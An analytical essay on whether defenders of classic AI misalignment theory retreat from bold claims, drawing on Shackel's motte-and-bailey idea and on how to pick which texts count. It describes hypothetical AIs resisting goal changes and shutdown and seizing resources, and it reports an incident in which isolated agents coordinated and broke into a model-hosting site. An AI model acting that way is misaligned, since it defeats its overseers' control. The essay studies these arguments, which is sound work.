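# Motte-and-bailey charges against classic AI misalignment theory, and which texts count when it is scored

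## The classic writing on misaligned AI and the complaint about its defenders

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers, or people in general, would want it to pursue. Small cases are mostly harmless. For example, a program playing a racing game may circle forever collecting bonus points because its programmers rewarded points and forgot to reward finishing. The first writers to worry about the problem at length were concerned with superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. They argued that it would pursue goals harmful to people unless somebody first solved a hard technical problem. Classic misalignment writing consists of their arguments, most of which are older than the AI systems now in use, and their later restatements of those arguments.

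The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, produced much of the classic literature on misaligned AI. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) states plainly that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out what we intend but would not necessarily act on it. Suppose programmers build a very intelligent system to carry out whatever plan it predicts will lead to a world without cancer. The shortest such plan might involve kidnapping people for experiments. It might also involve resisting anyone who tried to change the goal, since a changed goal would delay the cure. The system may know that its programmers would be appalled, but it does not take that into account when it ranks plans.

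Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm state the whole argument in two sentences at the start of a book chapter. They write that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that we could not stop it from achieving its goals, and that if those goals differ from ours, the result could be disastrous. Nearly everything else in the literature supports one of these two claims.

### The recurring claims

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) is a convenient list of the recurring claims.

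The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he imagined an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also allows exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that wants only paperclips exists somewhere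 in the space of possible designs. In the strong form, that agent need not be any more twisted or inefficient than its goal requires. If either form is true, a machine would not become moral just because it was intelligent enough to understand morality.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An agent with a goal for next year is more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists then and still has that goal. It also needs matter and energy, whether it wants to fill a galaxy with happy people or with paperclips. Stephen Omohundro (2007) makes a strong version of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, where he says these drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom makes the milder claim that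 many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals in a wide range of situations. He also describes cases where an agent would have reason to change its own final goals, for instance to make its promises credible to others.

The complexity of value is the claim that what people care about contains too much detail for any short description to capture. MIRI says that even our idealized preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that reproduced them would be long. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* makes the same point with a story about an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he specifies a large distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He could add a clause against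 explosions, but then she might fall from a window. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish shorter than an entire human morality is safe.

The fragility of value, as MIRI calls it, is the claim that a goal system can match ours nearly everywhere and still produce a future worth almost nothing to us. MIRI compares this to dialling nine out of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. The main example in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is boredom. A mind with all our values except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

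Neither complexity nor fragility implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. A long novel is still readable with a few misprints, but a single wrong digit makes a short phone number useless. Someone who shows that a machine can learn a very long description of human values has answered the worry about complexity, but still has to show how accurate the learned description is and how much its errors matter.

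The last claim is that an AI good enough at designing AI could improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself further, and so rise quickly to superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace this "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. In MIRI's 2013 version, the early gains come from things an AI can do fast, such as rewriting its own algorithms or buying (or stealing) server time. How much each gain would help produce the next was less settled, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presented this as a set of open questions.

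None of these claims yields the alarming conclusion alone. Orthogonality means only that a dangerous mind is possible. Complexity and fragility are meant to explain why programmers would fail to give an AI the right goals, and instrumental convergence why that failure would lead to conflict with people over resources and control. A fast rise would leave little time to notice and fix the error. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) wrote out the argument as she had heard it in years of conversation. Her version starts with a premise left unstated in MIRI's list, that the AI systems people build will be goal-directed. She thinks this premise is shakier than it looks, since a system can tend to bring about some result without seizing every opportunity to do so.

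### Who wrote it, and in what form

Classic AI misalignment theory has no single founding text. From 2007 on, Yudkowsky published essays on the blog Overcoming Bias and later on the forum LessWrong, and he wrote them to build on one another. In *Value is Fragile*, an extreme case, he says that the conclusion depends on about 75% of what he had posted on Overcoming Bias, and he states it without going through the arguments again. Someone who reads only that essay gets the boldest sentence in the series and little of its support. Yudkowsky also wrote for academic readers, notably in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited.

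Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, and Bostrom's appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Bostrom later expanded his case into the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Readers were already examining the book's exact wording that year. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, includes the remark that Bostrom supposes only that someone *could* program a superintelligence with stable, overriding final goals, and that the "could" is significant.

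MIRI published technical reports, blog posts and talks, which vary a good deal in how careful they are. Yudkowsky, in a 2016 talk, and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, in a 2017 talk, explain the problem through fables, including the enchanted broom from *Fantasia* that floods the room. MIRI also published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which Yudkowsky, its founder, and the economist Robin Hanson argue over the predicted fast rise in AI capability. Hanson has defended versions of the view that general intelligence is not a single thing that a machine could suddenly acquire.

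Wikis are the awkward part of the record because their pages move and change. Arbital, which its founders imagined as a successor to Wikipedia, hosted a large set of alignment pages written between 2015 and 2017. The project stopped in 2017, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) records that the LessWrong team later worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong. LessWrong also had an older wiki, whose page *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions that a summary could easily drop, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *Orthogonality Thesis* has gone through about 33 versions, with edits by Yudkowsky, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI and, in February 2025, by a user called Morpheus. A selection of pages can also seem more authoritative than it is. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a reading list drawn from Arbital,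 warns that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed its selection or order.

Two books for general readers complete the list. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was never part of MIRI, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines built to pursue fixed objectives are dangerous because people will state the objectives wrongly. He proposed building machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. It became a bestseller, and it is probably the only statement of the theory that many people have read or heard.

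### What language models changed

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a huge amount of human writing. Developers then train it further, typically by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. In the process, it learns a lot about how people judge things. A good model asked how to get an elderly woman out of a burning building will not suggest blowing up the gas main. Its developers may write guidelines for its conduct, but nobody writes out the complete ranking of outcomes that the owner of the Outcome Pump would have needed.

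That seemed to be a problem for part of the classic case. Grace had seen the problem in 2022 for machine learning in general. Leaving out boredom, she wrote, is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, whereas programs that learn faces from photographs almost never omit it. She guessed that people had absorbed the lesson of *Value is Fragile* in 2009 and had not revised it since. The argument grew sharper after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) offers as evidence that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what its users mean, even where their literal words would allow something else.

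Events since then have given the other side examples to cite too. In *Will AI Kill You?* (autumn 2026), the journalist Jesse Singal describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Singal calls this a low-stakes example of what the classic authors had warned about, a system that pursues its task single-mindedly and without malice. People now cite language models both for and against the old theory, so what the theory said matters more than it used to.

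### The complaint and the reply

Critics say that the theory's defenders have changed their story. On this account, the classic authors taught that it would be extremely hard to get human values into a machine at all. Language models then acquired a decent working grasp of those values from reading, and the defenders, instead of conceding a mistake as they should have, said they had only ever doubted whether a machine would *care*. The critics are describing what Nicholas Shackel calls a motte-and-bailey doctrine, a position that makes use of a bold claim but retreats to a safe one when challenged. The suspicion predates GPT-4. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a 2016 comment on Arbital, Anton Geraschenko complained that orthogonality was "true-but-useless" when people defended it and "useful-but-implausible" when they used it.

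Defenders answer that the critics misread the texts. They say a superintelligence would of course understand human values, and the hard part was always making it act on them. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, objecting that people were misrepresenting it. He points out that the story's Outcome Pump is not an AI. He says the story is about how complicated human values are, and therefore how much a builder must get a superintelligence to *want*, not about what a superintelligence could fail to understand.

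Both sides can quote real sentences, so quotation alone has not ended the argument. Barnett, for example, grants that MIRI never expected AI to misunderstand human values, but he still holds that MIRI's writers thought value specification would be hard. By value specification he means producing an explicit function or procedure that ranks outcomes about as people would. Deciding who is right first requires settling which of these essays, papers, talks, wiki pages and books make up the theory, and whether any of their writers have in fact retreated.

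## What must be shown before a change of claim counts as a retreat

A critic needs more than a bold sentence from 2008 and a cautious one from 2023 to show a retreat. People narrow their claims for many reasons, some of them good. The philosopher who named the motte-and-bailey doctrine had a more specific pattern in mind.

### Shackel's castle

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) described five rhetorical manoeuvres that he thought postmodernist writers depended on, and he named one after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, and the bailey was the land around it, protected by a ditch. The owners lived in the bailey because the tower was dark and damp. They could hold the ditch against a few raiders, but when a serious force came, they retreated to the tower until the attackers left, then moved back out.

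In a motte-and-bailey doctrine, the bold claims are the bailey, or land, and the cautious ones are the motte, or tower. Adherents want to hold the bold claims but cannot defend them for long. The cautious claims are easy to defend but not very interesting. Shackel identifies such a doctrine by its "systematic vacillation". Its adherents use the bold claims until someone objects, retreat to the cautious ones under criticism, and return to the bold ones once the criticism stops.

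Shackel's fullest example is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth "is already power". In the same few pages, Foucault explained that by truth he meant a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition for the word "truth" in the exciting passages, they become dull, ordinary remarks about institutions. He then argues that if Foucault was instead offering a real theory of what makes a belief true, the theory is false. Any such theory has to imply that "the sun goes round the earth" is true only if the sun does go round the earth. But societies once produced that belief by their usual procedures, so Foucault's theory would make it true and imply that the sun went round the earth.

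That is a high standard of evidence, because both claims come from one author, in one text, and any reader can repeat the substitution. Shackel does not always meet it. In an example about social constructivism, he takes the two halves of the supposed doctrine from opposite sides of the dispute. The bold claim, that no external world exists independently of human beings, comes from the physicist Alan Sokal, whose 1996 hoax paper parodied such views. The cautious claim comes from Stanley Fish, a literary scholar who was defending the sociologists of science. Shackel also admits that he has no room to defend his largest claim, that postmodernism as a whole is a motte-and-bailey doctrine. He hopes that a few cases will make it evident to readers who know the field.

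### Doctrines and the people who hold them

By 2014 bloggers had taken up the idea, and some of them called it a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. Shackel objected to both descriptions. A doctrine is a body of propositions, not an argument, so it cannot be a fallacy. Equivocation means shifting the sense of a word, and although some motte-and-bailey doctrines do this, including Foucault's, people can also move from a bold proposition to a cautious one while stating both clearly. A critic of classic misalignment writing therefore does not have to find a term in it whose meaning shifts. Someone can still commit a fallacy by using the doctrine in an argument. The crudest such fallacy, Shackel wrote, is to argue for the cautious claim and then conclude that the bold one is true.

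The distinction matters most when an accused group replies that one person made the bold claim and somebody else made the cautious one, a defence that is nearly always available. Shackel accepts this defence against a charge of fallacy, because a fallacy requires a single argument and two unrelated people have not made one together. He rejects it against a charge about a doctrine. He says that if people declare their adherence to a doctrine, a critic can fairly object when some of them advance the bold claim while others protect it by defending the cautious one.

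If differing claims from its members were enough to charge a group with a motte-and-bailey, almost any group with more than a handful of members would be guilty. Suppose one member of a vitamin society writes that vitamin D prevents most cancers, and another writes that people with a deficiency should take it. Both would call themselves supporters of vitamin D, and neither has retreated from anything. But if the society's officers put the cancer claim on posters, send the second member's careful paper to any doctor who complains, and reprint the posters a month later, the society has a motte-and-bailey doctrine, even though neither member has changed their claim.

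When the bold claim and the cautious claim come from different authors, a charge of retreat needs evidence that they share a doctrine. Declared adherence is good evidence if it covers the bold claim as well as the general topic, as when an author signs a statement of the claim or recommends an essay as a correct account of their own view. It is better evidence still if an author uses the two claims together, by making the bold one and, when challenged, citing a colleague's cautious argument as though it settled the matter. Silence is weak evidence, because nobody has time to correct everything that allies write. Working on the same problem or publishing on the same site shows only that authors share a subject. Hanson and Yudkowsky, for example, share a book in which they argue against each other.

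Shackel's 2005 paper does not meet the condition he set in 2014. In the 2005 paper he counts several schools as postmodernist, whether or not they use the name, because in his view they all deny that reason is objective. Their own declarations might have been different. This objection does not apply to his cases against Foucault and the sociologist David Bloor, which rest on each man's own writing. Bloor, for example, defined knowledge as whatever people take to be knowledge.

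### What Alexander added

Scott Alexander's blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) retold the idea for a wider readership. In his version, a person makes a bold statement, is challenged, retreats to an obvious statement and says they meant that all along. After the argument, they return to the bold statement. The words "all along" are an important addition because they make the retreat a claim about the past, which a reader can check against what the person wrote earlier.

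One of Alexander's examples comes from the AI debate. He says some people predicted a "singularity" with certainty because the word only means a time when technology is too different to imagine. The rest of the time, they used it to mean an intelligence explosion, which is far less certain. Alexander names nobody who did this, so the example illustrates the pattern but does not prove that anyone followed it.

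He also compares the manoeuvre with attacking a weak man, which means treating a real but unrepresentative statement of a view as the whole view. Someone debating the Pope, for instance, might respond only to the most violent believers. He thinks Rob Bensinger pointed out to him that the two fallacies are mirror images. Attacking a weak man replaces a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack, while a motte-and-bailey manoeuvre replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can therefore keep accusing each other indefinitely.

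Alexander recommends dropping the umbrella word and arguing about one specific proposition. He says that if it is at all hard to work out who is playing which trick, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier. This is good advice for people who want to know whether AI is dangerous, but it is less useful for judging how well a group of forecasters has done, because that requires finding out what they claimed.

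### Five things to establish

Neither writer gives a checklist. The following test combines their accounts, and it will serve for all the disputed cases examined later. To show that an author has retreated, a critic must establish that:

1. the two claims differ in strength, so that a person could accept the cautious one and reject the bold one;
2. the author asserted the bold claim, or relied on it for a conclusion;
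3. evidence or a serious argument against the bold claim then appeared;
4. the author responded by offering the cautious claim as what he or she had always meant;
5. the author afterwards kept the bold claim, or kept conclusions that need it.

A charge against a group requires the same five things, plus evidence that its members share a doctrine.

Showing that an author relied on a bold claim is harder than showing that the author asserted it. Shackel's treatment of Foucault suggests substituting the cautious claim wherever the argument seems to need the bold one and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If "singularity" only means that technology will become very strange, nothing follows about whether a machine will rewrite itself into a superintelligence, so anyone who draws that conclusion is relying on the bolder meaning.

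An author who claims to have meant the cautious version all along also has strong support if he published it before the contrary evidence appeared. Bostrom, for example, published his milder version of instrumental convergence in 2012, before the behavior of any chatbot had given him a reason to retreat.

The return to the bold claim is the easiest item to leave out, though both Shackel and Alexander treat it as part of the pattern. Someone who gives up the bold claim for good has conceded it. It can be hard to tell whether someone has given it up, because an unchanged conclusion proves nothing until we know how the argument fits together. Suppose an author sees four independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 50% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5⁴, about 94%. If evidence rules out one route, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.5³, about 88%, and the author can honestly stay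 very worried. If the disaster instead required four events to all happen, ruling out any one would remove the danger, and an author who stayed just as worried would owe readers a new argument.

### The possible verdicts

A verdict applies to one claim at a time, since the same author may retreat on one point and merely clarify another.

| Verdict | What the record shows |
| --- | --- |
| Retreat | One author did all five things |
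| Shared retreat | Adherents of one doctrine did them between them, some using others' cautious claims as cover |
| Open revision | The author admits having held the bold claim, and drops it along with whatever depended on it |
| Clarification | Earlier texts fit the cautious claim, and the author's conclusions need nothing stronger |
| Simplification | A short version for the public overstates a fuller one, and the author corrects it when challenged |
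| Disagreement | Different authors hold the two claims, and neither leans on the other |
| Misreading | The author neither asserted the bold claim nor relied on it |
| Weak man | Somebody did assert it, but that person does not represent the doctrine |
| Cannot be told | The texts are missing, ambiguous or too recent |

Clarification is the hardest of these to tell from retreat, because in both cases the author says "I always meant the cautious claim". Earlier texts sometimes settle the question. When they allow either reading, as both sides may find in Barnett's dispute with MIRI, the author's later conduct helps, because someone who was clarifying will keep to the cautious claim from then on.

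Simplifying a claim is innocent if the author supplies the missing qualifications on request and the advice to the public follows from the full version. It looks much worse if an author tells lay audiences year after year that disaster is certain, but admits only to specialists that it is just possible. The advice to the lay audience then depends on a claim that the author will not defend in front of people who can test it.

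A judge should be willing to answer "cannot be told" when the evidence neither proves nor disproves the charge. This can happen when a wiki page has changed without leaving a usable record of the old wording, or when an author has written nothing on the subject since the challenge, so nobody can say whether the bold claim came back.

A finding of retreat does not establish dishonesty, since people misremember their own views, often to their own advantage. It also does not refute the cautious claim, which may be both true and important. Shackel's statement that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine seems too strong, because the diagnosis shows only that support for the cautious claim was passed off as support for the bold one. Showing that the bold claim is false requires separate evidence.

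### An open revision

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a long LessWrong post, is a clear example of someone openly revising his views. Its author, who calls himself Roger and has followed the subject since 2009, says which of the worries in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* he has given up. Yudkowsky published that list in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Roger uses it because he never wrote a good list of his own, and he describes the exercise as a disagreement between his present and past selves.

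Roger sets some worries aside altogether for language models. One is that human values are too complex and fragile to specify. He estimates that a passable description of them would run to about a gigabyte, far too much to write by hand as a formula for rewarding an AI. Language models have since absorbed such a description from text, and he thinks they have been better than people at answering questions about human values since about GPT-4. Another worry he sets aside is that an AI might form concepts so alien that nobody could explain to it what a diamond is. He thinks badly designed rewards are still a problem, because developers still train models partly by reward, but a smaller and different one than before. He adds that users can talk a language model into playing almost any character, including a harmful one, a worry he says the field had barely discussed.

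Roger says his revision assumes that a future superintelligence will either be something like a language model or have one that it is willing to consult. He also thinks that an AI could understand human values and still not care about them. His estimate of the risk has fallen by at least half, partly for these reasons and partly because he thinks safety research has made progress. He is still far from comfortable. He guesses that researchers have done 10% to 20% of the necessary work, and on his timetable he does not expect them to finish before superintelligence arrives.

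None of this is a retreat. Roger says he held the old worries, explains why he dropped some of them, and lowers his estimate to match. He still concludes that superintelligence is very dangerous, but the 2022 list describes many separate ways for things to go wrong, one or two of which might be enough to kill everyone, and he thinks most of them still apply.

Roger can revise only his own views. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also reports that Yudkowsky has stopped advancing several of the 2022 worries, but this is testimony from a sympathetic colleague. Anyone judging Yudkowsky would need to find the change in Yudkowsky's own writing. Not everyone in the field accepted the list to begin with. Roger points to a reply that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, published within a couple of weeks, setting out where he agreed and disagreed. Nobody could fairly hold Christiano to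 the items he rejected.

### The charge inside the AI debate

*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post written after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, is by someone who shares the book's alarm but still takes the motte-and-bailey charge seriously. The book's main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The post explains why a reader might understandably hesitate to agree even to that. Agreement might seem to commit the reader to Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about the problem, or others might later use it to justify a giant regulator that stifles technology and solves nothing. The policy writer Dean W. Ball made a similar complaint about the Superintelligence Statement, a short public call for a ban on developing superintelligence. He called it a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly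 over the technology, and said it created a false appearance of consensus for that policy.

The supposedly safe claims in these complaints, such as "Everyone will die", are startling, not truisms. The complaints are also predictions about how people will use an agreement once they have it. That may be a good reason not to sign, but neither complaint describes anyone who responded to contrary evidence by claiming to have meant less. To charge the supporters with retreat, a critic would have to wait and see what they did next.

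*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* credits MIRI with having fairly consistently stated its most unpopular demand in public, including that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. The author thinks other groups have not always been so frank. A group that volunteers its boldest claim will find it hard to claim later that it meant something milder. The author does not think MIRI's staff always manage this, and asks people who promote simple statements to watch for the problem and push against it. One reader replied that a mild form of the manoeuvre might be justified if it helped to build a broad coalition against superintelligence, but still thought it a mistake to claim agreement where none existed.

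The post also discusses hedge drift, an idea from an earlier essay. An author publishes a carefully qualified claim, and other people drop the qualifications as they repeat it. The bolder version spreads, while the author can still point to the original wording if challenged. Some authors may want this to happen, and it is harder to catch than a change of position because nobody has changed position. The essay argues that authors who can foresee the drift and easily prevent it ought to do so. That rule is reasonable, but breaking it is a lesser fault than retreating. Authors are guilty of a retreat only if they go on using support that only the bolder version had won.

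A movement's growth makes the drift worse. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* gives the example of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. While it is growing, most of its members are newcomers who have not yet learned the qualifications, so outsiders mostly hear from them, however careful the leaders are. A critic who collected statements at random would mostly get the crude version of its claims.

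## Choosing the texts that count as the theory

Most critics look for quotations that suit their case, and defenders do the same. The literature is so large that both usually find them. Quotations therefore prove little until someone settles the canon, the set of texts that a scorer treats as stating the theory.

### Why both sides can find a quotation

Suppose 100 texts state the theory, and each has a 3% chance of containing a line that fits some later outcome, such as language models answering ethical questions sensibly. A given text lacks such a line with probability 0.97. If the texts are independent of one another, all 100 lack one with probability 0.97^100, which is a little under 5%. The chance that at least one text contains a vindicating line is therefore

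1 − (1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 95%.

If each text also has a separate 3% chance of containing a line that looks embarrassing after the same outcome, the chance of finding at least one such line is also 95%, and the chance of finding both kinds is about 91%. Each side can then quote a real sentence, although on average only three of the hundred texts support each side.

The 3% is invented, and real texts are not independent. Authors repeat themselves, and if only 20 of the 100 texts were distinct, the 95% would fall to about 46%. Longer texts would raise it, because they have more room for stray sentences. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky alone wrote something like a quarter of a million words for that wiki. So the existence of a matching line is weak evidence, and a scorer learns much more from how many texts in the canon contain one.

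With ten texts, the chance of a lucky match is only 26%, so a quotation from a short canon is stronger evidence than one from a long canon. But a short canon is also easier to rig, because swapping two or three texts can change the answer.

### Canons based on reputation

**Most cited works.** Counting citations seems objective and would pick out roughly the works that academics treat as central. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about practical faults such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended job. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, also concentrates on Bostrom and Yudkowsky in its account of the period when online communities and research centres formed. A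 canon of their most cited works would include *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter but leave out most of the forum posts. Counting citations would also give a critic's citation the same weight as an admirer's.

This rule favours different sides on different claims. Bostrom hedges more than most, which helps the defenders on orthogonality and instrumental convergence. His book helps the critics on the speed of AI progress, because its argument relies on a sudden jump in capability, as Adamczewski pointed out in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019).

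Secondary accounts can also blur the dates of claims. In its sketch of the field's origins, *Mind the Gap!* credits Yudkowsky with the claim that any superintelligence derived from current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. This closely matches the main claim of his 2025 book. A scorer who relied on the sketch might judge writing from 2008 by a claim from 2025.

Using an existing reading list leaves the choice of texts to someone else, which is an advantage if they compiled it before the dispute began. A good example is AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022). Its main author was Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research group. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. The list has 19 entries: four books, a book chapter, four preprints, a draft report, an article from the news site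 Vox and eight blog or forum items.

Thirteen of the list's 19 entries date from 2019 or later, and it omits the classic texts *Value is Fragile*, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, *The Basic AI Drives* and *The Superintelligent Will*. A scorer who used only this list would miss the Outcome Pump, the story at the centre of one of the main disputes. The list also includes texts that don't argue for the theory. Hanson wrote his half of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to dispute Yudkowsky's predictions, and *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* is a spoof about whether machines could ever be larger than people.

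Even the inclusion of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* can be disputed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, says the paper does not directly discuss existential risk. For further reading on existential risk from AI, *ARCHES* suggests Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's 2012 paper, among others. Of these two, AI Impacts lists only the chapter.

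Lists compiled in hindsight need more suspicion. When the LessWrong team imported Arbital in 2025, it recommended 19 pages as a starting point. They cover orthogonality, corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and "context disaster", the worry that an AI that behaves well in training may behave differently once it is smarter and deployed. None of the 19 is about the complexity of value. People choosing in 2025 know which of the old worries still look convincing, so a canon drawn from their choices will tend to favour the defenders. Nothing suggests that the team meant to flatter anyone, and it may simply have picked the best pages.

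Counting only peer-reviewed work would select for careful statements. Bostrom includes "with some caveats" when he states the orthogonality thesis in the abstract of his 2012 paper. Reviewers encourage that sort of wording, so a peer-reviewed canon would make the theory look modest and favour anyone who says that its authors never claimed much. It would also leave out most of the literature, including the eight blog and forum items on the AI Impacts list and nearly everything Yudkowsky wrote when he was most influential.

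A peer-reviewed canon with no cut-off date would also be dominated by newer papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, found that the number of AI safety publications per year has been growing since 2016, and attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning. A scorer would therefore mostly be testing claims by researchers who could already examine the systems they wrote about.

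Counting only texts from one institution, MIRI, makes the target clear and includes talks and blog posts as well as technical reports. This usually favours critics, because informal posts contain more unguarded sentences than journal articles do. The rule is sensible for a charge against MIRI, but it leaves out Bostrom, Russell and Christiano, so it is a poor choice for a charge against "the theory".

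Even this boundary is not entirely clear. It excludes many of Yudkowsky's blog essays but includes Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. MIRI's purpose has also changed. When Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, its mission was to build safe advanced AI, and he cited the enormous good that such a system could do. Anyone who scores "MIRI's position" therefore has to specify which year's position they mean.

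### Canons based on readers and authors

One rule is to count the versions of the theory that most readers encountered, mainly in bestsellers, magazine articles and videos. By August 2026 the Goodreads page for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had about 21,600 ratings and 2,052 reviews, and some people have read the reviews without opening the book. This rule favours critics because popular versions leave out qualifications. It also means that the theory includes sentences that no classic author wrote.

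Reviews of Bostrom's book show how much a retelling can change its claims. In one of the most prominent, from March 2018, the reviewer writes that a slow takeoff would probably last "at most a year or two". Bostrom calls a takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, "slow" only if it lasts decades or centuries. The same reviewer rates the book's record after three and a half years as "depressingly good", citing programs that had mastered Go and chess. Their success supports the claim that machines would improve quickly, but has little bearing on whether their goals would be harmful. By contrast, a software engineer who reviewed the book in 2015 found the case so thin that he suspected there must be "a lot more argumentation somewhere".

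That engineer was right that more argument existed, though it might not have persuaded him. A canon of popular texts can show what the public heard, which is what a scorer needs to know if the complaint is that the public was misled. It can't show how well the classic authors supported a claim, so for any other complaint the scorer should count a popular piece only if a classic author wrote it or approved its wording.

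One rule is to count only **what the authors now endorse**. This suits someone who wants to know whether to worry about AI today. It is useless for testing a charge of retreat, because it removes the old claims that the charge is about, and it favours defenders more than any other rule. The note that Yudkowsky added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024, for example, is good evidence of how he wants people to read the story now, but it does not by itself establish what he meant in 2007.

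It can also be hard to tell what someone endorses. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Grace wrote with Nathan Young in 2024, names people who have discussed each argument favourably. For the main argument, about capable AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, it names Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In a footnote, Young gives an 80% probability that each person endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation. If the four cases are independent, the chance that he is right about all of them is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Most people who write "as the classic authors believed" give no such estimate.

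### Grace's outline, and the risk of a tidy summary

The remaining rule is to use a later reconstruction, in which someone reads widely and writes the argument out as numbered claims. The best-known is the one in Grace's 2022 post, which she calls the basic case. Shorn of its supporting reasons, it has three parts:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
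2. If they build goal-directed ones, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, for us, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

The literature has no founding text and badly needs an outline like this, which puts the premises in order and gives critics something definite to attack. Other people took it up at once. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* goes through her objections one by one to find any that might change the mind of its writer, who thinks all three claims are likely.

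In a footnote, Grace attributes the outline to "countless conversations in the AI risk community, and various reading". She warns that others may already have filled the gaps she finds, in writings she has not read, and says that she hopes to read other people's arguments at some point, "but this is not that day". She had published the AI Impacts bibliography less than four weeks earlier, so she knew what there was to read. The outline is therefore a useful record of what people around her were saying, but not of what any particular author had published.

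As a result, the outline mixes arguments from different decades, and no single author may ever have held all of them. Its second part combines the fragility of value, from 2009, with the worry that machine learning will produce systems whose goals differ from the ones they were trained on, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out in detail in 2019. Its third part is the claim that at least one of two things is true, that AI might destroy humanity rapidly or that it might gradually come to control the future. *Superintelligence* argued mainly from the rapid version. According to Adamczewski, Grace was among those who had stopped relying on a sudden jump, so on this point her summary reflects her own side of an ongoing dispute.

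The wording also becomes more certain within the post. In her outline, Grace writes that a given system is "likely" to be goal-directed and that the outcomes it wants will "probably" be terrible. In the headings above her objections, she writes that superhuman systems "will be" goal-directed and that their goals "will be bad". *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* presents the claims without the hedges, as the headings do. Headings have to be short, so nobody was being careless, but a scorer who started from the second post would be testing a stronger theory than the one in Grace's outline.

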